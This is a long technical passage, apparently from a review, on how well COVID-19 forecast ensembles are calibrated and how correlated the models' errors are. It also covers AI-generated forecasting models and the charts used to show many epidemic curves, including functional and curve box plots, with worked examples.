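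Over the whole period, only one team, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels. It stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record does not include Delta or Omicron. The lowest coverage was 23%. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any level.

These figures measure how sure each model was rather than how far apart the models were, so they don't test the hypothesis directly. They do show that most teams forecast too low on the way up and too high on the way down. If the models all follow the recent trend, they can agree closely just before it changes, when their errors are about to be largest.

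When only one or two models predict a change, as happened at the start of new waves, the interquartile range gives no warning of it.

### Unreliable ensembles that pass the tests

Even the tests weather forecasters use can mislead. One compares the average spread with the average error, using the equation given earlier. Another, the rank histogram, counts how often the outcome falls below all the members, between the lowest two, and so on. If the outcome is statistically interchangeable with the members, every position is equally common and the histogram is flat.

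Dirkson and Buehner show that an unreliable ensemble can pass both. The expected difference between the two sides of the spread-error equation is

(σₓ² − σᵧ²) − 2(*c*ₘ − *c*ᵧ) − (μₓ − μᵧ)²

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of a member and of the outcome over the whole record, *c*ₘ is the covariance between two members, *c*ᵧ is the covariance between a member and the outcome, and μₓ and μᵧ are the averages. The difference is zero if all three brackets are zero, but also if they cancel.

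In one of their simulations, the outcome has a variance of 1 and each member a variance of 4, so the members' standard deviation is twice the outcome's. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between each member and the outcome. The formula therefore gives (4 − 1) − 2 × (3.3 − 1.8) = 0, and the rank histogram is flat. Yet when the ensemble predicts something far from normal, the outcome tends to lie among the members closest to normal. Epidemic models that exaggerated every wave and every lull could also produce a flat histogram.

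Dirkson and Buehner examined five-day temperature forecasts from Canada's operational 20-member ensemble over one summer. In the southeastern United States, the ensemble's spread matched its error once the average bias was removed, but its forecasts varied too much from day to day and still predicted extreme heat too often.

The test can also lead to the wrong correction. In another simulation the members again swing twice as widely as the outcome, and every correlation, between members or with the outcome, is 0.9. The average variance among the members is 0.4 and the squared error is about 1.0, so the ensemble looks overconfident and seems to need widening. But halving each member's distance from the long-run average reduces both numbers to about 0.1 and makes the ensemble reliable. Widening the ensemble with random noise also lets it pass the test, but makes the members' swings even more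 exaggerated.

Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the averages, variances and correlations separately. That is harder for epidemics, which have no stable long-run average. A practical alternative is to test forecasts separately by phase, as Johansson and colleagues did, so that good coverage between waves can't make up for bad coverage during them.

### Does agreement only mark the easy weeks?

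In a week when COVID-19 numbers barely change, the models' forecasts differ little, and almost any forecast does well, including one that predicts no change. Agreement could therefore be associated with small errors even if the models were no more accurate than that simple forecast.

Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, tested whether agreement made price forecasts more reliable for 232 assets, mostly shares. Versions of Google's Gemini model with seven different sets of instructions, such as looking for accounting risks or following economic cycles, predicted how much each price would change over about three months. Four rounds between April and July 2026 gave 928 outcomes. Ramdowar sorted these into four equal groups by the standard deviation of the seven predictions and compared the average of the seven with a forecast of no change.

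| Disagreement | Average error of the seven combined | Average error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 |
| Second quarter | 13.14 | 13.09 |
| Third quarter | 16.10 | 15.81 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 |

The average error was twice as high in the group with the most disagreement as in the group with the least. But the no-change forecast's error rose just as much, although it made no use of the advisers. The advisers disagreed more about assets whose prices had recently been volatile, and volatile prices are hard for anyone to predict. The quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility had an average error of 7.97 percentage points, lower than the quarter with the least disagreement, though this advantage almost vanished when the first round was excluded.

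The result doesn't carry over directly to epidemics. The typical predicted change was only about 3%, and the errors of two forecasts can't differ by more than the forecasts themselves do, so the two columns were bound to be similar. Epidemic models often predict that counts will double or halve, so their errors can differ by much more. Ramdowar founded the company that runs the forecasting platform, although the finding is unfavorable to it.

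Agreement about direction gave a less stable result. When at least six of the seven advisers predicted the same direction, the sign of their average was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% otherwise. Using the majority's direction instead gave 53% and 54%, so the advantage disappeared. As in the shape-based study, the value of agreement depended on how the members' forecasts were combined.

### A no-change control for epidemics

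The Hub already has a suitable comparison in its baseline, which projects the latest weekly count forward. The test would take four steps:

1. For each state, week and horizon, calculate the spread of the members' medians, preferably on a logarithmic scale.
2. Sort the forecasts into groups by spread, separately for each horizon. Models tend to differ more and miss by more at longer horizons, so mixing horizons would create a correlation by itself.
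3. In each group, compare the error of the median ensemble with the error of the baseline.
4. Repeat the sorting with something anyone can see on the day, such as how fast counts have changed in recent weeks, and check whether the spread adds anything.

Two invented results show what the comparison could reveal:

| Spread of the members | Median ensemble's error | Baseline's error, result 1 | Baseline's error, result 2 |
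|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Large | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In result 1, the models' error is a third lower than the baseline's whether or not they agree, so agreement only identifies the weeks that are easy to forecast. A hospital could still use agreement to decide how many spare beds to keep, but recent changes in the counts might work as well. In result 2, the models' error is three quarters lower than the baseline's when they agree and no lower when they disagree, so agreement shows when to rely on them.

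Nobody appears to have published this test for epidemic forecasts. Johansson and colleagues compared models with the baseline in each phase but did not sort the weeks by disagreement. They found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline on state forecasts overall, and that the baseline beat most teams during rises and falls only because its intervals were wider. Béchade and colleagues had both things the test needs, since their seven-day average is a no-change forecast, but they report its error only for all outbreaks together. Their data and code are public, and the Hub's archive includes the baseline's forecasts, so the test could be run without making new forecasts.

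## How much does agreement count when models share data and methods?

How much agreement among COVID-19 models counts depends on how much of their error they had in common. If ten people measure a field separately and all come within a metre of each other, the result is probably good, but if they all used the same stretched tape measure, they would agree just as closely and all be wrong. The COVID-19 models were only partly independent, because many of them shared data and methods.

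### Common errors and individual errors

Suppose an ensemble has *N* members that are right on average, and each member's errors have a standard deviation of *s* deaths. Let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors. When *r* is 0, one member's error doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, the members always miss by the same amount in the same direction.

For values in between, think of each error as the sum of two parts. One part is common to all members and has variance *rs*². The other belongs to that member alone and has variance (1 − *r*)*s*². Averaging the forecasts leaves the common part as it is and divides the variance of the individual parts by *N*, so

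typical error of the average = *s* √[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

The common part moves every forecast up or down by the same amount, so it has no effect on how far apart they are. The spread comes only from the individual parts:

spread of the members = *s* √(1 − *r*)

With 28 members that each typically miss by 100 deaths, the two formulas give:

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Spread of the members | Equivalent number of independent models |
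|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 100 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 71 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 63 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 32 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the members typically lie 32 deaths from their average, while the average typically misses by 95. A reader who uses the spread to estimate the likely error will therefore expect an error about a third of its actual size. If the errors were independent, the same reader would expect far too large an error. The spread and the error match at a correlation of 0.5, which arises when the members' forecasts and the outcome are independent random draws from the same distribution. The correlation is then exactly 0.5 because any two members' errors compare separate draws with the same outcome.

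The last column is *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*], which cannot exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand models reduces error no more than averaging two independent ones. At 0.9, averaging a second model with the first reduces the typical error only from 100 deaths to 97.

Models can share errors without sharing methods, because part of every outcome is unpredictable and all the models miss that part by the same amount. A high correlation between their errors is therefore weak evidence that teams copied each other, but the spread of the forecasts leaves out shared error whatever its cause. Neither the spread nor the correlation reflects a constant bias common to all the models, such as predicting 50 deaths too many every week.

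### Correlations among the Hub's case models

In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg studied models that forecast weekly cases for the Forecast Hub between July 2020 and December 2022. For each pair of models, they correlated the errors over the forecasts that both had made. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups with similar errors, the average within groups was 0.82, and with four groups it was 0.91. Many pairs exceeded 0.95, while correlations between groups were much weaker and some were negative. Dudley and Eisenberg conclude that the ensemble contained only a few distinct families of models.

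Some of the rise from 0.60 to 0.91 occurs because the models were grouped by similarity. Dudley and Eisenberg's looser selection, which admitted up to 58 models and allowed 20 groups, gives better evidence. One group still had 14 models with an average correlation of 0.86. By the formula above, those 14 are equivalent to about 1.15 independent models.

The correlations also depend on the period. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) model had a positive correlation with a US Army Corps of Engineers model and negative correlations with Columbia University's models, although the Army's and Columbia's models were strongly correlated. This can happen because the pairs' forecasts overlapped in different months. Large errors dominate a correlation, so the figures may mostly reflect the models' errors in a few big waves.

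Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the similarity among models to shared data and incentives. Most teams relied on case, hospital and death counts, and only a few added information such as mobility, wastewater or internet searches. Teams tune their models to reduce their own errors, and organisers often weight the models by the same scores, so a team gains nothing by making its model different.

#### What independence would be worth

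From April 2020 to November 2021, the median model among 28 in the Hub had an average error for deaths 0.87 times that of the naive baseline. The ratio was 0.67 for the best model and 0.66 for the combined forecast, so combining dozens of models reduced error by only 1% of the baseline's compared with the best one. This somewhat understates the benefit of combining, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best.

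Dudley and Eisenberg illustrate the effect of correlation by imagining 28 much weaker models, each with a relative error of 0.95. They calculate that if the errors were independent, the average would have a relative error of 0.95/28, or about 0.03. But averaging divides the *variance* of the error by 28, so it divides the size of the error only by the square root of 28, which is about 5.3. The correct figure is 0.18. The average would still be a very good forecast, but it would improve on the baseline by 82% rather than 97%.

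They estimate an improvement of around 50% when errors are moderately correlated and 20-odd per cent when they are strongly correlated, but these figures seem to contain the same mistake. The formula gives 32% for a correlation of 0.5 and 10% for 0.9. The correction strengthens their main point, since correlation reduces the benefit even faster than they calculated.

The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation from the errors. If all 28 models had the median relative error of 0.87, a correlation of about 0.56 would give their average forecast a relative error of 0.66. That correlation is close to the 0.60 for cases, although the match is rough because the models differed in skill and the Hub mostly used a median instead of a mean.

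Dudley and Eisenberg recommend several changes:

- Modellers could use new kinds of data, or train their models to avoid repeating the ensemble's errors, provided the result still beats the baseline.
- Organisers could take correlation into account when they set weights, or combine similar models with each other before adding them to the rest.
- Hubs could publish error correlations and each model's contribution to the combined forecast, next to the usual rankings.

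They did not test any of these changes on past forecasts. The weights would be hard to set if correlations shifted from one period to the next, so they suggest recalculating them over a moving window.

### What does one model add to the others?

An analyst can measure a model's contribution by removing the model and seeing whether the combined forecast gets worse. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (Kim, Ray and Reich, 2024) calls the difference in accuracy the model's importance. Suppose three models predict 350, 360 and 480 deaths and the recorded count is 400. The average forecast is 397, which misses by 3.

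| Model | Prediction | Error | Average without this model | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | −50 | 420 | 389 |
| B | 360 | −40 | 415 | 214 |
| C | 480 | +80 | 355 | 2,014 |

A model's importance here is the squared error of the average without it minus the squared error with it, so a positive number means the model improved the average. Model C is the least accurate but has by far the highest importance.

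To see why, let *e* be a model's error, *E* the sum of the other models' errors and *n* the number of models. The importance then splits into three terms:

importance = −*e*²/*n*² − 2*eE*/*n*² + (2*n* − 1)*E*²/[*n*(*n* − 1)]²

For model C these are −711, +1,600 and +1,125. C loses 711 for its own large error. It gains 1,600 because it missed on the opposite side from A and B, and 1,125 because A and B missed on the same side as each other, which left a large error to correct. A model that repeated A's forecast would get no credit for missing on the opposite side. Accuracy and similarity of errors therefore both matter.

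Interval widths work the same way. In one simulation, Kim, Ray and Reich combined three forecasts of a quantity whose true standard deviation was 1. Two were overconfident, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7, and the researchers varied the standard deviation of the third. The third forecast was the most important when its standard deviation was anywhere from 0.7 to about 2.4. The average was exactly right when it was 1.8, which is far too wide for a single forecast.

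#### Deaths in Massachusetts

The invented case resembles a real one from 27 November 2021, when nine models forecast deaths in Massachusetts for the week ending 25 December. CovidAnalytics-DELPHI had the worst weighted interval score, 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm. It was also the most important to the combined forecast, because it was the only one to predict too many deaths. The other eight predicted too few, so removing DELPHI moved the combined median further from the recorded count.

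Over all of 2021 in Massachusetts, more accurate models tended to be more important. DELPHI's value that week also depended on the outcome. If deaths had turned out lower, the same forecast would have moved the average in the wrong direction, and nobody could have known in November which would happen.

#### Ten models over two years

Removing one model from the full ensemble shows what it adds to all the others. A model may look useless by this test only because another model supplies the same information. Kim, Ray and Reich therefore also add each model to every smaller set of the others and average the improvements, giving each set size equal weight. The method adapts the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. It requires an ensemble forecast for every subset of models, or 1,023 forecasts for ten models, and the number doubles with each extra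 model.

They applied both tests to ten models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states from November 2020 to November 2022, combining the forecasts by averaging their quantiles. If a model had not submitted a forecast, they gave it the worst score for that state and week.

| Model | Weighted interval score | Importance, all subsets | Importance, added last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 2.81 | 0.71 |
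| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 3.11 | 0.92 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 1.87 | 0.17 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | 1.06 | −0.21 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| Hub baseline | 52.1 | 0.10 | −0.62 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.94 | −1.00 |

The more accurate models were mostly the more important ones, but the two rankings differed. USC-SI_kJalpha scored clearly worse than MOBS-GLEAM_COVID but contributed more to the ensemble. One possible reason, which Kim, Ray and Reich did not test, is that the pool also contained UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM, which builds on the same simulator as MOBS-GLEAM_COVID.

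Five of the ten models made the combined forecast worse when added last. Leaving out missing forecasts instead of penalizing them reduces that count to three. The results also depend on combining forecasts with a mean. DELPHI would have been less valuable to the Hub's actual ensemble, which used a median, because one forecast barely moves a median.

### How many models are enough?

Averaging more models reduces error less when the models' errors are correlated. If each model typically misses by 100 deaths and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6, the average of four models typically misses by 84 deaths and the average of 28 by 78. If the errors were independent, the averages would miss by 50 and 19.

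Becker and colleagues found this kind of levelling off in the European Hub. They used forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France over 52 weeks from March 2021. For each country they formed every possible ensemble of two or more models, leaving out models and combinations that were available for less than half the period. They then compared the score of each ensemble's median with that of the median of all available models.

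Most of the improvement came as ensembles grew from two models to four. Beyond that, scores usually levelled off or improved slowly, though forecasts of deaths in Poland kept improving as models were added. With few exceptions, ensembles of at least four models beat the naive baseline. The gap between the best and worst ensembles of a given size also narrowed as the size grew. Some of this narrowing occurs because large subsets of one pool share most of their members, but the gap also narrowed among small ensembles with no members in common.

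Becker and colleagues advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take their plain median. They cite an American analysis by Fox and colleagues that also found diminishing returns from adding models beyond four. CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) notes that single models of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) can still beat the combined forecast, especially when it has few members.

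The figure of four to six models is an average over many possible ensembles. It doesn't mean that four nearly identical models are enough, and the European pool couldn't be used to test that because it had no nearly identical models.

#### Picking the best, or the most different

Some small European ensembles beat the full one, but they were hard to identify in advance. As an earlier section described, choosing the best recent performers gave no consistent gain, and for deaths it more often made forecasts worse. The clearest exception was a weighted median for cases in Poland, a result Becker and colleagues suspect was due to chance. In theory the right weights should beat equal ones, but in practice equal weights do about as well, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from a short and noisy record.

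Choosing for diversity did not clearly help either, which seems to contradict the mathematics. For any set of forecasts *x*ᵢ with mean *x̄* and an outcome *y*,

(*x̄* − *y*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If the models' own errors stay the same size, more disagreement therefore makes the average more accurate. For models A, B and C, the squared error of the average is 3,500 − 3,489 = 11.

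In practice, the individual models' errors don't stay the same size. If model C had predicted 600 deaths instead of 480, the variance would have nearly quadrupled, but the average would have missed by 37 instead of 3. Most of the extra disagreement would have come from model C's larger error. Neither the distance between forecasts nor a label such as "mechanistic" can show whether a model usefully offsets the others' errors or is just a bad model. Becker and colleagues suggest that later work compare the models' data or the pattern of their errors over time, which is closer to what Dudley and Eisenberg measured.

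### Do many models from one AI system count as many?

Until recently, each additional model needed a team to build and maintain it. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün and colleagues at Google describe ERA, a system that produces forecasting models automatically. A large language model writes a forecasting program, ERA scores it on past data, and the language model rewrites it to improve the score. ERA keeps every version and chooses which one to develop next, balancing the best versions against less-explored ones. Each run for COVID-19 went through 2,000 versions.

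For the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model for each period based on its scores over the previous six weeks, then forecast hospital admissions in 52 states and territories. Its average weighted interval score was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC Hub's combined forecast.

That comparison was unfair to the Hub. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, point out that ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, after hospitals had corrected their reports, while the Hub's teams had only the uncorrected figures. They sorted the forecasts by how much the latest data point was later revised. ERA and the Hub scored the same when the revision was 1% or less, but ERA's score was 31% better when it was more than 25%. They attribute almost all of ERA's advantage to the corrected data.

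The following season, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, including Reich, avoided this problem by submitting forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in real time (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). They combined several AI-written models instead of selecting one, and the combination consistently matched or beat CDC's combined forecasts. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leader boards for all three diseases. AI-written models can therefore forecast as well as the best human ensembles, but this result does not show how independent the models are of one another.

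#### The ancestry of fourteen models

In the earlier study, Aygün and colleagues also generated many models side by side, and 14 beat the Hub's combined forecast over three weeks in April 2025. Ten of the 14 were hybrids. To make the hybrids, the researchers had ERA rebuild eight of the Hub's models from their teams' short public descriptions. A language model then compared the rebuilt versions in pairs, and ERA wrote programs that combined the strengths of each pair. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both of the models they combined.

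The models used most often to build the successful hybrids were a simple seasonal average from Carnegie Mellon University and a University of Massachusetts model that extrapolates from the past six weeks. ERA also gave its models the same historical admissions data and tuned them to the same score. The 14 models are therefore closely related, and several are derived from models already in the Hub.

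Models that share data or methods can still make different errors. Aygün and colleagues compared the text of the AI-written programs and found that they clustered by method, but similar code can produce different forecasts, and different code can produce the same ones. Martinson and colleagues describe the models in their live test as methodologically diverse, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their errors differ. A good score for the combined forecast doesn't show this either, because averaging even four models with an error correlation of 0.6 gives a forecast 16% better than one model alone. The direct check would be to correlate the AI-written models' errors with each other and with those of the human teams' models, as Dudley and Eisenberg did for the Hub's case models.

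How a hub should count models that share data and methods depends partly on how much their agreement means. CDC's COVID-19 ensemble of October 2026 combined 13 forecasts. If someone submitted 14 AI-written models separately, the median of the 27 would always lie between the lowest and the highest of the 14, whatever the other teams predicted. A chart would show 27 lines, and more than half of them might agree closely. Google has instead entered an ensemble, which CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists as one model among those of universities and public agencies, so any errors that its parts share count only once in the median.

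## Which charts can show many forecasts at once?

A chart of 27 forecasts needs 27 lines, plus 27 intervals if it shows each model's uncertainty. Designers can draw the forecasts separately, which keeps their disagreement visible but crowds the chart, or merge them into a summary. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026), a study of climate charts, notes that summaries reduce clutter but may hide clusters that individual forecasts can reveal.

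Suppose five models forecast weekly hospital admissions in a city whose hospitals can cope with 800 a week. All five predict the same wave, with a peak of 1,000 admissions, but each forecast puts the peak in a different week.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
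| Model C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Model D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

### Charts that draw every model

The simplest chart for showing many forecasts, often called a spaghetti plot, has one line per model. For the five models, it shows five peaks of equal height, one after another, so a viewer can see that the models agree about the size of the wave but disagree about its date. Viewers can also see groups of models and outliers.

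The lines don't show each model's own uncertainty, and adding dozens of overlapping intervals would hide the lines. An extreme forecast also squeezes the others together. If four models predict 310 to 420 deaths and a fifth predicts 9,000, the four span only about 1% of the chart's height. On a logarithmic scale from 100 to 10,000 they span about 7%, but that scale also makes a doubling of deaths look small.

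Small multiples give each model its own panel, which leaves room for its intervals. But comparing forecasts across panels is harder than comparing lines on one chart. When each panel has its own vertical scale, as in Ray and colleagues' chart of Ohio death forecasts, a forecast of 400 and one of 9,000 can look alike.

A heat map has a row for each model and a column for each week, with darker colours for higher predictions. Even 37 models would fit without overlapping. The five models would form a dark diagonal stripe, but only if the designer sorted the rows by the date of the peak. In alphabetical order, the dark cells of 37 models would look scattered. Colour gives only a rough idea of the numbers, and the map has no room for intervals.

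### Charts that merge the models

Some charts add a best and a worst case to the median. The worst case can mean the curve of the most pessimistic model or the highest prediction for each week. In the example, the highest weekly predictions add up to 6,000 admissions, three times the total that any model predicts, and stay at 1,000 for five weeks in a row. Neither version comes with a probability, and one faulty model can set the worst case for the whole ensemble.

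An interval band shades the range between two quantiles around a central line. A fan chart nests several such bands, with the colour fading towards less likely values. Both show probabilities, but not how many models contributed to a band or whether their forecasts form one group or two. If there are two groups, the band can cover the gap between them, where no model predicts the outcome will fall.

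### What COVID-19 charts did in practice

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations*, analysed 668 charts, maps and infographics about the pandemic. All were in English, aimed at the general public and published between 22 January and 31 July 2020. Only 57 of them showed forecasts or estimates of how the virus was spreading, and 48 of those gave some indication of uncertainty:

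| How the chart conveyed uncertainty | Number | Share of the 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction intervals | 29 | 60% |
| Several models or scenarios | 14 | 29% |
| Text only | 5 | 10% |

Most of the 29 interval charts that Zhang and colleagues collected had a line with a shaded band, and only four had several bands. Of the 14 charts comparing models or scenarios, nine were ensemble plots and five showed several hypothetical outcomes, for example as small maps of how an outbreak would spread under different control measures. The collection therefore had about twice as many charts with one band as charts with several forecasts. Zhang and colleagues gathered charts as they came across them, so the shares may not hold for all COVID-19 charts.

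On 7 April 2020, the forecast chart of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington had a shaded band. By 11 September, users had to switch the band on. From 1 April 2020, the *Los Angeles Times* published heat maps made of rows of coloured blocks, known as Pez charts, but these compared the course of the epidemic between places, not models.

### Why a band can hide the peak

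Designers usually calculate a band one date at a time: they take all the predictions for a week, find the percentiles, and move on to the next week. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that this systematically understates peaks. For the five models, the weekly summaries are:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
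|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 75th percentile | 0 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Mean | 20 | 100 | 300 | 380 | 400 | 380 | 300 | 100 | 20 |

Every model predicts a week with 1,000 admissions, more than the 800 the hospitals can cope with, but neither the median nor the top of the 50% band goes above 400. The chart doesn't show the 1,000-admission week because each model expects it at a different time, so in any given week at most one model in five is above 800. The median also totals only 1,400 admissions, while each model predicts 2,000. The mean has the same total as the models but spreads it over a low, wide hump.

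The band of weekly percentiles correctly shows what the models predict for each week, so it is useful to someone drawing up the nursing rota for week 5. It does not show whether the hospitals will run out of beds at some point, which is often the more important question in an epidemic.

If the curves never crossed, the same quarter of them would be highest on every date, and 25% of the peaks would lie above the 75th percentile for their date. In the example, all five peaks do, because each is 1,000 and the 75th percentile never exceeds 400. More peaks lie outside the band when the curves differ more in timing. Curves have less time to cross in a four-week Hub forecast than in projections that run for months.

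Averaging curves from different research groups date by date can also distort their shape. In *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean*, Tomo, Tamano and Yoneoka (2026) took the incubation period, infectious period and reproduction number from six studies published between February and July 2020. They put each set into the same model of a population of one million, a version of SIR with an extra group for people who are infected but not yet infectious. The peaks ranged from about day 50 to after day 500. The date-by-date mean and median were too low and had several peaks, although each of the six curves had only one.

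Their remedy is to shift the curves by up to 120 days before averaging them, and to require that the result still obeys the equation for the infectious group. This gives a single wave that peaks around day 130. The type of average still matters a great deal. One version implies a reproduction number of 3.25 and an infectious period of 3.6 days, while another implies 2.06 and 7.1 days. A single aligned curve also hides the disagreement about timing, which here was more than a year.

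### The curve box plot

Juul and colleagues propose ranking whole curves instead of the values on each date. An ordinary box plot shows the median of a set of numbers and a box around the middle half. To make one for curves, an analyst needs a way to decide which curve is in the middle.

Band depth measures how central each forecast is among the others, and it is easiest to explain with single numbers. *Spatiotemporal Detection and Uncertainty Visualization of Atmospheric Blocking Events* (2026), which applies the method to weather ensembles, defines a number's depth as the share of all pairs that have it between them. The forecasts 310, 340, 380, 420 and 9,000 make ten pairs. The number 380 lies between the two numbers, or is one of them, in eight pairs, compared with seven for 340 and four for 310. The deepest number, 380, is the median.

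For curves the steps are:

1. Draw a few curves at random from the ensemble, or take every possible pair, and shade the band between the lowest and the highest of them on each date.
2. Check which curves in the ensemble stay inside this band from beginning to end.
3. Repeat with other samples. A curve's band depth is the share of bands that contain it.
4. Rank the curves by depth. The deepest is the median curve.
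5. Take the deepest half of the curves and shade everything between their lowest and highest values on each date. This envelope is the box.

With bands made from pairs, the depth of a curve *y* among *n* curves is

depth(*y*) = (number of pairs whose band contains *y*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

In *Functional Boxplots*, Sun and Genton (2011) calculate the depth of four curves, with each of the six pairs forming a band. One curve lies inside five of the six bands, so its depth is 0.83. Each of the others lies only in the three bands it helps to form, so its depth is 0.5.

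#### The five models again

The five models show a weakness of this rule. Each is the only one to predict 1,000 admissions in its peak week, so its curve extends outside every band formed without it. All five have a depth of 4/10, so the rule does not distinguish the middle model from those at the edges. Mirzargar, Whitaker and Kirby (2014) warn in *Curve Boxplot* that depths can be close to zero for most curves when an ensemble is small or noisy.

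The usual solution is the modified band depth, which counts the share of the time that a curve spends inside each band. Model C is inside the band between A and B for four weeks out of nine, for example, and inside the band between B and D for eight. Averaged over all ten pairs, the depths are 0.84 for C, 0.78 for B and D, and 0.64 for A and E. The deepest half, rounded up, is B, C and D, and their envelope is:

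| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the box | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Median curve (model C) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom of the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box now goes well above the hospitals' limit of 800. The median curve is a forecast that a model actually made, with the right peak and total. Mirzargar and colleagues showed plots of this kind to about ten experts at the US National Hurricane Center, who liked that the median is an actual forecast, because an average storm track may be physically impossible. A hurricane forecasting site has since started using curve box plots, and UCAR's *Guide to the Curve Boxplot Visualizations* explains them to visitors there.

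### What the curve box plot loses

The box still has an edge that no model predicted. Its top stays at 1,000 for three weeks, and the admissions along it add up to 4,000, twice the total of any model. *A Geometric Approach to Visualization of Variability in Functional Data* (2017) criticizes the method in general for ranking whole curves but then building the box point by point.

The box is also not a 50% prediction interval. It contains half of the curves from beginning to end, so on a typical date it contains more than half of the values. In week 4, it covers the predictions of four models out of five. An analyst who checked its coverage week by week, as forecasters do with ordinary intervals, would expect well over 50%.

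The choice of depth measure affects which curves are in the middle. Modified depth avoids ties but is less sensitive to shape, because a curve can stay inside the bands most of the time and still behave oddly for a short period. Sun and Genton tested this on sets of 100 simulated curves, about a tenth of which had a brief spike. With modified depth, the plot marked 55% of the spiked curves as outliers. Ranking by strict depth, and using modified depth only to break ties, raised this to 95%. The second method looks safer for epidemics, where a brief spike may be the most important part of the forecast.

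Neither method catches a curve that has an unusual shape but stays close to the others. In another of their simulations, the plot found none of these curves. *Total Variation Depth for Functional Data* (2016) points out that such curves can even rank among the deepest half, and so help set the edges of the box. A forecast with two small waves could rank this high in an ensemble where all the others have one. In *Trajectory Functional Boxplots*, Yao, Dai and Genton (2019) measure how much each curve wiggles relative to the rest. They set the oddly shaped curves aside, rank the others, and draw the odd ones back in as outliers.

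Sun and Genton's rule for outliers extends the box up and down by 1.5 times its height on each date and flags any curve that goes beyond this limit. In the example it would flag models A and E, only because they peak two weeks earlier and later than model C. The hurricane experts thought that outliers might not be useful to the public but would help modellers. However, a chart for hospitals should also include the model that forecasts the earliest wave.

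#### Curves from several models

Band depth was designed for a sample of curves from one source, and it is harder to apply to an ensemble of rival models. The Forecast Hub's files contain weekly quantiles, not curves. An analyst could connect each model's weekly medians and rank the resulting lines, but this would ignore the models' intervals. If a team calculates its medians from its own simulations separately for each date, its line will also have flattened peaks before anyone combines the models.

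Hubs that collect trajectories, such as the European Scenario Hub, avoid this because each model's curves show its uncertainty. The analyst must still decide how many curves to take from each team. If one model supplies 100 curves and two others supply 20 each, most of the bands come from the first model, and its forecasts will tend to look central whether or not they are better. Taking the same number from each gives the models equal weight.

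The ranking can also mislead when the forecasts form separate groups. Suppose five models predict constant levels of 200, 220, 600, 980 and 1,000 admissions. The forecast of 600 is the deepest, with a depth of 0.8, because it lies between the two groups, although no other forecast is close to it. *Visualization tools for uncertainty and sensitivity analyses on thermal-hydraulic transients* (Popelin and Iooss, 2014) shows the same problem in the bagplot, a related plot whose median falls in the middle even when few curves are there. Anyone who suspects two groups should cluster the curves first and draw a box for each group.

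### Drawing a few representative curves

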